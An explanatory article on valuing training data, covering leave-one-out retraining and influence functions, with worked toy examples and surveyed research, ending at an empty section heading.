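# Leave-one-out and gradient-based valuation of training data: how they are computed and where they disagree

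## What it means to value a training example

Training data valuation measures how much individual training examples affect a machine-learning model, such as an image classifier, spam filter or large language model. Researchers also call it data attribution or influence analysis. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit many examples, such as labelled images or passages of text. They use valuations to find labelling errors, choose data for later models and trace unwanted behaviour to its source. Buyers and sellers of data want to base prices on valuations.

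The direct way to value an example is to remove it, train again and compare the two models. This requires one training run per example, which is infeasible for a large model. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) therefore divides the field into methods that retrain and methods that estimate the outcome from gradients, which training computes anyway. Methods from the two groups often rank the same data differently, partly because of approximation error and partly because they measure different things.

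### Training, gradients and the Hessian

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. A loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on an example z. Training on n examples means searching for the θ that makes the average loss as small as possible:

R(θ) = (1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

A toy model with one parameter illustrates most of the important points. Suppose the model outputs the same number θ for every input, and the training examples are the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The loss on an example z is half the squared error, ½(θ − z)², so the average loss is smallest when θ is the mean of the examples, 3.

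The gradient ∇L(z, θ) is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a training algorithm takes small steps the opposite way. In the toy model the gradient of an example is θ − z, and at θ = 3 the three examples have gradients 2, 1 and −3. These add up to zero, so θ = 3 minimizes the training loss. Removing an example moves the minimum to the value of θ at which the remaining gradients add up to zero.

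How far it moves depends on the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss,

H = (1/n) × [∇²L(z₁, θ) + … + ∇²L(zₙ, θ)]

and it gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move. In a direction of high curvature a small shift restores the balance; in a flat direction the parameters travel a long way first. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, read the inverse of the Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" that the other training examples put up against the removal of one. In the toy model H is simply 1. In a model with a million parameters it is a table with a million rows and a million columns, a trillion entries in all, and much of the research on valuation is about ways of not writing that table down.

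### The removal effect

Let θ be the parameters after training on all the data, θ′ the parameters after training without the example z, and q the query, meaning the test input (or set of inputs) of interest. Then

removal effect of z on q = L(q, θ′) − L(q, θ)

A positive removal effect means that the query loss rose when the example left, so the example was helpful. A negative one means that it was harmful. For the toy model, with two different queries, the arithmetic gives:

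| Example removed | New θ | Effect on query 2 | Effect on query 5 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | +0.625 | −0.875 | −0.125 |
| 6 | 1.5 | −0.375 | +4.125 | +1.875 |

Even in a model this small, a training example's resemblance to the query is a poor guide to its value. The training example 2 is identical to the first query, but the example 1 helps more on that query because it does more to offset the pull of the 6.

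Sign conventions differ between papers. Hammoudeh and Lowd define leave-one-out influence as above. Koh and Liang's raw score is the change in query loss when an example receives slightly more weight, so a positive score means the example is harmful. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) keeps that convention. Koh and Liang flip the sign and divide by n before they compare their scores with retraining. From here on, a positive score means the example is helpful, whichever sign the original paper used.

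The definition assumes that training on the same data always produces the same model. This is not true of neural networks, because their starting parameters and the order of the data depend on a random seed. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore distinguish an example's influence in one training run from its expected influence, which is the average over many runs.

### Three uses of the word "value"

In the narrowest sense, the value of a training example is its effect on one prediction. An engineer needs this quantity to explain why a model gave a particular strange answer. Values for one query do not carry over to another. In the table above, the ranking of examples for query 5 is the exact reverse of the ranking for query 2.

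A developer who is cleaning a dataset cares instead about average performance on a whole test set. Most methods add up the effects on individual queries, so large effects in opposite directions can cancel. Example 1 in the table has an average effect of zero, although removing it changes both predictions by as much as removing any example that a developer might call important for query 2.

The third use is to allocate money or credit, usually to participants, meaning people or organisations that each contribute a set of examples. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates valuation, which assigns a number to the data, from compensation, which turns that number into a reward. Removal effects are hard to turn into rewards because some are negative and they need not add up to the total benefit of the data. Shapley values, which average an example's contribution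 over many subsets, add up to that total by construction. Prices also depend on things that no training run can measure, such as the buyer's budget. Payment also gives participants a reason to manipulate their scores, and according to *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026), the literature rarely considers participants who do this while keeping their data useful.

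None of these is the same as the usefulness of data for future training. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that text which helped form an ability may add little once the model has it, while text that has contributed nothing so far may become useful later. It also argues that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole data mixture are separate interventions, so an estimate for one does not justify another. Its main example is an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic output from a language model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores for toxicity cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half of all documents cut it by 33% but raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 21%. Later analysis attributed part of the problem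 to shared function words and to isolated odd words in harmless text, both of which had raised document scores.

### Origins in statistics

The mathematics is older than the neural networks people now apply it to. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied essentially the first derivative of a statistical estimator, which measures how quickly the estimate changes when an observation at a given point receives a tiny amount of extra weight. For the mean, this curve is a straight line, so a far-off observation can move the estimate without limit. Hampel wanted to find estimators that are less sensitive to such observations.

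Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, started from deletion. Cook called refitting without the observation a "natural first step" and defined a distance between the regression coefficients with and without it, scaled by the uncertainty of the coefficients. For linear regression nobody has to refit anything, because the distance follows from the full fit alone:

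D = (t²/p) × v/(1 − v)

Here p is the number of coefficients, t is the observation's residual (its error under the fitted line) divided by the standard error of that residual, and v is its leverage, which is high for observations with unusual inputs. An observation needs both a sizeable error and some leverage to matter. In Cook's first example, a dataset of US employment from 1947 to 1962, the year 1956 had the largest t, 1.83, but a distance of only 0.23. The most influential year was 1951, with a smaller t of 1.64 but a distance of 0.61. Cook remarked that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War, and as far as anyone knows, the observation is not an error.

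Statisticians of that period worked with very small datasets; Koh and Liang cite a 1980 study with 24 observations and 10 parameters. In 2017, they brought the derivative approach to machine learning, using an approximation that never builds the Hessian explicitly. Their first comparison with retraining used a digit classifier with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters. Most later gradient-based work is an extension or a criticism of that paper.

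### Checking an estimate against retraining

An influence score is any method's estimate of how much a training example affects a query, and it should be judged by how well it agrees with a measurement. The obvious measurement is the removal effect. A researcher picks some examples, retrains the model without each one in turn, and compares the measured effects with the scores.

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is the Spearman correlation. It replaces every value by its rank and then correlates the ranks. With m items and no ties,

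ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (m(m² − 1))

Spearman correlation is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It compares only ranks, so scores that are all a hundred times too large still get a 1. This doesn't matter to someone looking for the ten most harmful examples, but a perfect correlation guarantees very little to someone who sets payments in proportion to the scores.

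Removing a single example is a poor test of valuation methods on large datasets because, as Deng and colleagues note, the resulting model is often indistinguishable from the original. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposes removing many examples at once and measuring the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, one trains models on random subsets of the training data, each containing a fixed fraction of it, and records each model's output for the query. The predicted output for each subset is the sum of the influence scores of its examples. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over queries. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 trained models were sufficient, and the same models can be used to test every method.

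The LDS assumes that the effect of a group is the sum of the effects of its members. In the toy model, this assumption can lower the LDS even when the scores are exact removal effects. Suppose the scores are those effects for query 2, and the output is the negative of the loss, so that higher is better. With subsets of two examples, the LDS must be 1, because keeping two of the three examples is the same as removing one. With subsets of one example, each sum is a single score, and the scores rank 1 first, 2 second and 6 last. But the model trained on 2 alone predicts the query perfectly and beats the model trained on 1 alone, so the LDS falls to 0.5. A method can therefore get a higher LDS by estimating something other than the effects of single removals.

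In practice, LDS values are mostly well below 1. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) computed the LDS of TRAK, Park and colleagues' own gradient-based method, using 50 retrained models in each setting. The LDS was 0.32 for a classifier of cats and dogs, 0.46 for a music generation model and 0.17 for the language model GPT-2. When they computed scores from GPT-2 before fine-tuning it on any of the data being scored, the LDS was 0.18, compared with 0.16 for scores from the fine-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the LDS measures how well scores describe a class of training runs, including random variation, rather than how well they explain one particular trained model.

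### Indirect tests

Retraining hundreds of models takes a lot of compute, so many papers test whether the scores help with a practical task, most often finding mislabelled examples. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 training emails for a spam filter and ranked the emails by self-influence, the estimated effect of each example on its own loss. In a simulation, checking emails in this order repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest training loss first or checking at random, so the scores contained useful information beyond the loss itself.

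That result does not show that the removal effects are right. Suppose a method ranks the 100 mislabelled examples in a set of 1,000 at the top and shuffles the other 900. It would score perfectly on detection even though its ranking of 90% of the data is random. The test also uses each example as its own query, so it doesn't measure how examples affect anything else. Wrong labels tend to produce large losses and large gradients, which very different formulas can detect. In *Integrated Influence* (2025), all the methods compared detected flipped labels about equally well on two standard image datasets. Zhang and colleagues computed scores from untrained networks with random parameters, and three of the four methods they tried, including TRAK, still found flipped labels better than chance.

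Park and colleagues add that results on such tasks may depend too much on the details of the task to allow comparison elsewhere. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models, however, tests attribution by its practical use, on the ground that agreement with retraining is not enough to establish usefulness. Detection is the right test for a team that wants to clean up labels, provided that the test includes simple baselines that need no attribution, which *DATE-LM* warns papers may overlook. A good detection result does not settle questions about removal or payment.

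### The families of methods

The methods differ in what a developer must have saved and what they must compute, and only some are designed to measure the effect of removing an example from the training data.

| Family | What it needs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | One extra training run per example | The removal effect, measured directly |
| Retraining on subsets, including Shapley values | Many training runs on different parts of the data | The average effect of an example across subsets |
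| Influence functions | The final model, with gradients and an approximate Hessian | The removal effect, by extrapolation from a tiny change in weight |
| Gradient dot products | The final model, or several checkpoints (copies saved during training) | How far training steps on the example lower the query loss, ignoring curvature |
| Unrolling | A full record of the training run, including data order and step sizes | The removal effect within that particular run |

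## Leave-one-out retraining: procedure and cost

Leave-one-out (LOO) retraining measures the removal effect directly. For one training example and one query, the steps are:

1. Train the model on all n examples and record the query loss.
2. Delete the example.
3. Train again with the same settings, such as the model's architecture, the step sizes and the number of passes through the data.
4. Record the new query loss and subtract the old one.

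The procedure works for any kind of model and needs no gradients or assumptions about the loss. Most of the difficulty is in step 3.

### What "the same settings" means

A neural network's training run also depends on its seed. If both runs use the same seed, they start from identical parameters, and the difference between their results is the example's effect in that particular run. If the second run uses a new seed, the difference also includes variation from the change of seed, which would occur even if both runs used identical data.

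Reusing the seed is not enough to keep the runs alike. Training code usually shuffles the examples and cuts them into batches, small sets that it processes together in one step. Suppose each batch holds eight examples and the fifth example is removed. If the later examples each move up one place, the ninth joins the first batch, the seventeenth joins the second, and so on. If the code reshuffles the shorter list, the new order may have little in common with the old one. Leaving the fifth place empty keeps all the other batches intact, but code that averages over the batch then gives each of the seven remaining examples a weight of 1/7 instead of 1/8.

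A researcher can also continue training the already trained model without the example, which is much quicker than retraining from scratch. But that model has already learned from the example, and further training on the other data may not undo this.

*LoRIF* (2026), which introduces a gradient-based method that stores gradients in compressed form, includes a controlled LOO experiment using GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and 1,024 training passages from Wikipedia. The experimenters picked 50 passages at random before computing any influence scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each left out a different one of the 50 chosen passages. This took 2,550 runs and covered fewer than 5% of the passages in a very small dataset. Runs with the same seed shared their initial parameters, data order and batches, except that deleting a passage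 shrank one batch from eight passages to seven. The measured effects, averaged over seeds, had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.40 with the new method's scores and 0.36 with those of a rival method.

### The cost of a full pass

For a dataset of 50,000 images and a model that trains in ten minutes, one run per left-out image takes 500,000 minutes, or about 347 days of compute. Using ten seeds per image takes about 9.5 years. The runs are independent, so a thousand machines could finish the ten-seed runs in three and a half days, but the total compute stays the same. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that anyone who keeps the retrained models can answer later queries just by evaluating those models. At 100 megabytes per model, storing the models from one run per image would take five terabytes.

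Ten seeds may also be far too few. According to *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020), estimating one example's effect with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs, so estimating the effects of all n examples in a dataset takes on the order of n/σ². The effect here is the change in the probability that the model classifies a query correctly. With 50,000 examples and a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the formula gives about five million runs, or about 95 years at ten minutes each.

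### Models with a cheap exact answer

Linear regression needs no retraining, because the effect of a deletion follows from the full fit. Let each example have an input vector x and a target y, and let β be the coefficients. Write A for the sum of xxᵀ over all examples and b for the sum of xy. The least-squares coefficients satisfy Aβ = b. After one example (x, y) leaves, the new coefficients β′ satisfy

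(A − xxᵀ)β′ = b − xy

Replacing b by Aβ and rearranging gives

β′ − β = −A⁻¹x × e′

where e′ = y − xᵀβ′ is the new model's error on the deleted example. This error seems to require the new model, but it does not. Multiply both sides by xᵀ and write v = xᵀA⁻¹x. The left side becomes e − e′, where e is the example's error under the full fit, so e − e′ = −v × e′. Hence e′ = e/(1 − v), and

β′ − β = −A⁻¹x × e/(1 − v)

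The number v is the leverage that appears in Cook's distance. It lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the fit at x depends on the example's own target. Including the example pulls the fit towards it, so the error e is smaller than it would be if the example were left out. Dividing e by 1 − v corrects for this. With a leverage of 0.9, an error of 0.1 in the full fit becomes an error of 1.

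For a query with input u and error r under the full fit, deleting an example adds s = uᵀA⁻¹x × e/(1 − v) to the error. If the loss is half the squared error, the removal effect is rs + ½s². The toy model with examples 1, 2 and 6 is a regression in which every input is 1, so A = 3 and every leverage is 1/3. The example with value 6 has an error of 3. Dividing by 1 − 1/3 gives 4.5, so deleting the example moves θ by −4.5/3 = −1.5. For the query with value 2, r = −1 and s = 1.5, so the effect is −1.5 + 1.125 = −0.375, which matches the result of retraining. Valuing the whole dataset takes one matrix inversion and a few multiplications per example.

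Park and colleagues use a formula of the same shape for logistic regression. It multiplies the leverage-like term in the denominator by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct label. In this case the result is an approximation, because the formula replaces retraining with a single step towards the new minimum.

A nearest-neighbour classifier needs no retraining, because it stores the training examples and labels each query by a vote among the k closest. Suppose k = 3, the query is a cat, and its nearest neighbours in order are a cat, a cat, a dog and another dog. The correct label gets two of the three votes. Removing either cat brings the second dog into the top three and reduces the correct label's share to one third. Removing the first dog also brings in the second, but the share stays the same. Removing an example outside the top three has no effect. Hammoudeh and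 Lowd describe a method by Jia and colleagues that extracts features with a pretrained network and computes these effects exactly, in time proportional to n log n. Jia and colleagues found rankings similar to those from actual LOO retraining, though the computed effects are strictly effects on the nearest-neighbour model.

### Why single effects shrink as the data grow

The training loss is an average, so each example has a weight of 1/n. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats removing an example as reducing its weight to zero. Because this change is small, the parameters move by roughly 1/n times their sensitivity to the example's weight. In the regression formula, the same factor comes from A⁻¹, which shrinks as data accumulate because A is a sum over all the examples.

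In the toy model, removing an example z from a set of n examples with mean m moves θ by (m − z)/(n − 1). With three examples, removing the 6 moves θ by −1.5. With 10,000 copies of each example, removing one 6 moves θ by −0.0001, and the effect on query 2 shrinks from −0.375 to about −0.0001.

As the number of training examples n grows, the effect of removing one example shrinks, but random variation between training runs need not. If the noise stays the same while n doubles, the effect halves and each example needs four times as many runs. There are also twice as many examples, so measuring the whole dataset takes eight times as many runs.

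In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) compared seed noise with the effect of much larger changes to the data. They trained networks on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, using 40 seeds for each half. For the median query, the variance due to the seed was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of half. The ratios were only 0.19 and 0.39 in two language tasks that started from pretrained models.

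These figures give a rough estimate of the effect of removing a single image. If the effects of individual images are additive and similar in size, the squared effect of one image is about 4/n of the variance between random halves, where n is the number of training images. On CIFAR-10, the seed variance would then be about 43,000 times the squared effect. With independent seeds, a researcher would have to average about 86,000 runs with the image and 86,000 without it to reduce the standard error of the difference to the size of the effect.

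Leave-one-out effects are easier to measure in a smaller dataset. By the 1/n rule, effects among the 1,024 passages in the *LoRIF* experiment should be roughly 200 times as large as in the full corpus of 232,585 passages, but they are effects within the smaller dataset rather than the full corpus.

The rule can fail when an example is nearly the only one with a certain feature. A then hardly grows in that direction as other data arrive, so the leverage stays close to 1 and the effect can remain large. Something similar happens in neural networks. On CIFAR-100, which also has 50,000 training images, Feldman and Zhang found about a thousand pairs in which a single training image raised accuracy on one test image by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. When the estimated increase was above 40 points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs.

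### Small proxy models

One way to save compute is to retrain a smaller or simpler model and assume that the same examples influence the original model. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang compared ResNet50, an image classifier, with three other architectures, including the smaller ResNet18. The sets of influential examples overlapped strongly, and the differences between them seemed to correspond to differences in the models' accuracy. This suggests that a proxy should be about as accurate as the model it replaces, which limits how small it can be.

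A more drastic shortcut failed. Feldman and Zhang trained ResNet50 once on all the data, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained only that layer on subsets. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 examples whose removal lowered the model's accuracy on the example itself by at least 25 percentage points, while full retraining found 18,099. The frozen layers had already learned from every example, so leaving an example out of the last layer's retraining did not remove its influence on them. The test scores support this explanation. The partly frozen models reached 75.8% accuracy when the last layer was retrained on 70% of the data, while networks trained only on 70% reached 72.3%. Nearest-neighbour proxies have the same weakness if their features come from a network trained on the data being valued.

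### Random subsets shared among many examples

An LOO run provides information about only one example, whereas a run on a random subset provides some about every example, because each is either in or out. To estimate subsampled influence, Feldman and Zhang train many models on random 70% subsets. For each example, they subtract the average result of the models trained without it from the average result of those trained with it. With 4,000 models, each example is present in about 2,800 training subsets and absent from about 1,200. Reaching a given precision takes on the order of 1/σ² runs for the entire dataset, instead of that many per example.

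Training 4,000 models at ten minutes each takes 28 days. With that many models, Feldman and Zhang's error bound is at most 3.5 percentage points per estimate, which is small enough to find effects of 15 points but far too large to find an effect of 0.01. In two separate sets of 2,000 runs, they found 1,095 and 1,062 high-influence pairs, and about 82% of each list also appeared in the other. As a check, they removed all the training images in such pairs. Accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy.

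The estimator measures an example's average effect when 30% of the data are missing, rather than the effect of removing it from the full dataset. An example that is redundant in the full dataset may therefore matter in subsets that lack its near-copy. The estimator also compares subsets of equal size, so other examples take the place of the missing one. The toy model exaggerates both differences. With subsets of two and query 2, the estimates are +1.375, +0.0625 and −1.4375 for the examples 1, 2 and 6, compared with removal effects of +1.5, +0.625 and −0.375. The ranking is the same, but the estimated harm from the 6 is almost four times as large as its removal effect.

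In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) fit a regression to the results of the subset runs. The resulting datamodel gives each training example a weight. It predicts the output for a query by summing the weights of the examples in the subset, as the LDS does, and then adding a constant.

For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data. Optimized code cut each run to 17 seconds, so a machine with eight graphics processors could train 40,000 networks a day. They then fitted the weights with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. The penalty is essential because there are 50,000 weights to estimate. Without it, 300,000 runs gave worse predictions than 10,000 runs with it.

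This is six runs per training image, so it takes more compute than a single LOO pass. The estimates are more precise because each image is present in about 150,000 runs and absent from the other 150,000. On new random halves, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of 100 retrained networks. The weights also predicted the effects when Ilyas and colleagues removed selected groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full dataset, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. For a fifth of the 300 test images they examined, they estimated that removing fewer than 40 well-chosen training images would cause a misclassification.

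A datamodel describes the average network that a training procedure produces and cannot explain the quirks of one trained model. A linear datamodel also gives an example the same effect whatever else is in the training set, as Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) point out in *DSDM*. Ilyas and colleagues found that weights from different subset sizes were better at predicting different kinds of removal, so no single weight for an example suits every purpose. Mass retraining also remains infeasible for language models, so Engstrom and colleagues, who had 217 million candidate passages, estimated the weights with TRAK instead.

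### Removing whole groups

Deleting a whole source of data has a larger effect than deleting a single example, and requires far fewer runs. Isonuma and Titov (2024) used this approach in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* to measure how eight pretraining datasets affected toxic, biased and untruthful output from a model with 125 million parameters. Leaving out each dataset in turn takes eight training runs, plus one on all the data. This measures the total effect of each dataset but doesn't identify which examples in it were responsible.

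Removing a group of examples can also shorten training, an effect that is negligible for a single example. If the number of passes through the data stays fixed, removing a quarter of the data removes a quarter of the training steps, so a large dataset can look influential merely because training is shorter without it. Isonuma and Titov therefore kept the number of steps fixed. The model then trains more on the remaining data, so the comparison measures the effect of replacing one source with more of the others.

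Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, controlled for training length by comparing each deletion with the removal of an equal amount of randomly chosen data. Their 152-million-parameter model was learning arithmetic from a mixture of web text and four kinds of synthetic exercise. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they deleted one kind of data at a time and ran each condition with three seeds, for 18 runs in all. The model solved 148 of 200 test problems after random removal, 126 without isolated arithmetic facts, and none without worked examples, although the worked examples also shared the format of the test.

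Removing the web text raised the score by 15 problems. But it also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%, so the gain does not show that the web text itself was harmful. Deleting any one kind of exercise instead lowers the arithmetic share to 43%, so those comparisons have the same problem in the opposite direction.

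## Influence functions: estimating removal from the final model

An influence function uses only the trained model to estimate the effect of removing a training example. It gives the rate at which the parameters that minimize the training loss begin to change as the example's weight in that loss decreases. The estimate assumes that they keep changing at that rate until the weight reaches zero.

### Deriving the formula

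Take the average training loss R(θ) and subtract an adjustable amount ε of the loss on the example z:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes R(θ) − ε × L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the original model. Every example has a weight of 1/n in R, so at ε = 1/n the weight of z is zero and θ(ε) is the model trained without it. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every ε

∇R(θ(ε)) − ε × ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Because the left side is zero for every ε, its derivative with respect to ε is also zero:

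[∇²R − ε × ∇²L(z)] × dθ/dε − ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

At ε = 0 the bracket is the Hessian H, which gives

dθ/dε = H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

The chain rule turns this movement of the parameters into a change in the query loss: multiply by the query's gradient. Setting the change in weight to 1/n then gives the estimate:

removal effect of z on q ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, derive the formula in this way.

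Removing z from the training data shifts the parameters in a direction that raises the loss on z. The product H⁻¹∇L(q, θ) does not depend on z, so it needs to be computed only once per query. Each training example then requires one gradient and one dot product.

Koh and Liang tested what each part of the formula contributes, using a logistic regression trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. In logistic regression, an example's gradient is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong label, so badly fitted examples count for more. Without this factor, the scores overestimated the influence of many training images. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. Many of the training 7s actually harmed the prediction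 for a test 7.

### What the derivation assumes

The training loss must be a sum with a separate term for each example, because otherwise an example has no single weight to reduce. In *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*, Deng, Tang and Ma (2024) give the example of Cox regression, which models the time until an event such as a patient's death. Each term compares a patient who died with all those still at risk, so one patient can appear in many terms. For such losses, they return to a more general definition from robust statistics, which changes the data distribution instead of the weights. Their estimates came close to those from retraining.

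The loss must also have second derivatives. Support vector machines, a type of classifier, use a loss made of two straight pieces joined at a kink, so its curvature does not indicate how close an example is to the kink. When Koh and Liang applied the formula to a support vector machine, it greatly overestimated the effects of removal. They then replaced the kink with a smooth bend for the influence calculation only, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes.

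The derivation assumes that exactly one θ minimizes the loss. A strictly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction everywhere, has at most one minimum. The derivative itself requires only a point with zero gradient and an invertible Hessian, which is all that Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) assume in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*. In that case, θ(ε) is the nearby solution that the original model shifts to, and retraining from new initial parameters may lead to a different one.

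The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum, where the gradient is zero. For training that stopped early and left a gradient g, Koh and Liang analyse a Newton step, which moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss. After a small change in the weight of z, this step is approximately −H⁻¹g, which is the same for every example, plus the movement that the influence function predicts. The formula can therefore still distinguish between examples, although actual retraining would add the effect of further training.

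The Hessian must be invertible, which it is not if the parameters can move in some direction without changing the gradient. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant to the Hessian's diagonal. Bae and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding a penalty for moving the parameters away from where they were, so it changes the quantity being estimated. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that neural networks usually violate these assumptions, because their loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions and developers rarely train them to convergence.

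Finally, the formula extrapolates from a tiny change in weight to complete removal. This can go wrong even when every other assumption holds.

### A three-point example

Suppose we fit the line y = θx by least squares to the points A(1, 4), B(1, 0) and C(3, 3). The sum of xy is 13 and the sum of x² is 11, so θ = 13/11, or about 1.182. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient of an example is −xe, where e = y − θx is its residual. The Hessian of the mean loss is 11/3, so the estimated change in θ from removing an example is −xe/11.

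| Example removed | Residual e | Influence estimate | True change in θ | Leverage x²/11 | 1/(1 − leverage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.818 | −0.256 | −0.282 | 1/11 | 1.1 |
| B | −1.182 | +0.107 | +0.118 | 1/11 | 1.1 |
| C | −0.545 | +0.149 | +0.818 | 9/11 | 5.5 |

By absolute size, retraining ranks C first and influence functions rank A first. Multiplying each influence estimate by the factor in the last column gives the true change, so omitting that factor accounts for the whole error. The factor changes the estimates for A and B by only 10%, but it multiplies the estimate for C by 5.5, which is enough to reverse the order of A and C.

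The factor arises because removing point C also removes curvature. C contributes 9 of the total curvature of 11, so only 2 remains after its removal, and the same gradient moves θ 11/2 times as far. The influence function divides by 11 as if C were still there. If C has weight w in the sum, the best fit is θ = (4 + 9w)/(2 + 9w). Reducing w from 1 to 0.5 raises θ by only 0.126, while reducing it from 0.1 to 0 raises θ by 0.310. The influence function extrapolates to w = 0 from the slope at w = 1, where the curve is flattest.

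Another explanation starts from Geertsema and Geertsema's result that, to first order, deleting an example has the same effect as moving its target onto the model's fit. At x = 3 the line predicts 3.545. Moving C's target from 3 to 3.545 and refitting raises θ by 0.149, exactly the influence estimate. But the refitted line passes through 3.992 at x = 3, so C is still below the line and still lowers θ. Moving the target up to the line again adds another 0.122 to θ. Each further move adds 9/11 as much as the one before, and the total is 0.149/(1 − 9/11) = 0.818. At that point C lies on the line and no longer affects the fit, which is equivalent to its being absent.

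In the earlier toy model with the examples 1, 2 and 6, every example has leverage 1/3, so influence functions understate every parameter change by a third but still rank the changes correctly. They put two changes in the wrong order of size only when the examples' leverages differ enough.

The estimates also reverse the order of A and C by size of effect on a query. For a query with input 1 and target 2, the true removal effects of A, B and C are +0.270, −0.090 and −0.335, while the influence estimates are +0.210, −0.088 and −0.122. The signed ranking, from most helpful to most harmful, is still correct. Because the missing factor is always positive, omitting it cannot make a helpful example appear harmful, or the reverse. It can change the signed ranking only by reordering examples that are all helpful or all harmful.

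Correcting the change in θ only partly corrects the query estimate. Multiplying the true change for C by the query's gradient gives −0.669, twice the actual effect, because the query loss is also curved. Getting the exact effect requires evaluating the query loss at the corrected θ.

### Approximate leave-one-out

The correction replaces the full Hessian with the Hessian of the remaining examples:

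θ′ − θ ≈ (nH − ∇²L(z, θ))⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

This is a single Newton step on the loss without z, starting from the original model. If the loss is quadratic, the step reaches the new minimum exactly. *Approximate Cross-Validation in High Dimensions with Guarantees* (2019) notes that this case includes linear regression with a penalty on the squared coefficients. For other losses an error remains, because the curvature changes as the parameters move.

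Inverting a new matrix for each example would be expensive. In linear and logistic regression, however, the Hessian of one example is c × xxᵀ, where c is the second derivative of its loss with respect to xᵀθ. The Woodbury identity, a standard formula for updating an inverse, then gives

(nH − c × xxᵀ)⁻¹x = (nH)⁻¹x/(1 − h), with h = c × xᵀ(nH)⁻¹x

The same inverse can therefore be used for every example. In least squares, c = 1 and h is the ordinary leverage. In logistic regression, c = p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability.

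Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018), in *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error via approximate leave-one-out*, used this identity to estimate how well a model predicts new data. Leave-one-out cross-validation does so by predicting each example with a model trained on all the others. Approximate leave-one-out (ALO) computes those predictions from the full fit:

prediction for x without its own example ≈ xᵀθ + (ℓ′/ℓ″) × h/(1 − h)

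Here ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the example's loss with respect to xᵀθ. For point C, xᵀθ = 3.545, ℓ′ = 0.545, ℓ″ = 1 and h/(1 − h) = 4.5, so the formula gives 6. This is correct, since the line fitted to A and B alone has a slope of 2.

After the original fit, ALO requires one matrix inversion and two matrix multiplications, while true leave-one-out requires n fits. Rahnama Rad and Maleki proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, the difference between the two error estimates shrinks to zero as the numbers of examples and parameters grow together, even if there are more parameters than examples. They also extended the method to the lasso, a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, by applying the formula only to the nonzero coefficients. Theory for more complicated penalties is still incomplete. *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out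 with Blockwise Nonsmooth Regularization in High-dimensions* (2026) does not establish a general bound on the error of the Newton step.

TRAK starts from the ALO formula but leaves out the denominator, because Park and colleagues found that dropping it made no significant difference to performance. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analysed the version with the denominator for models with fewer parameters than examples. They found that ALO introduced much less error than TRAK's other two approximations, which treat the network as linear in its parameters and compress the gradients by random projection. So for a neural network, restoring the denominator may do little while these larger errors remain.

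### Models with many parameters

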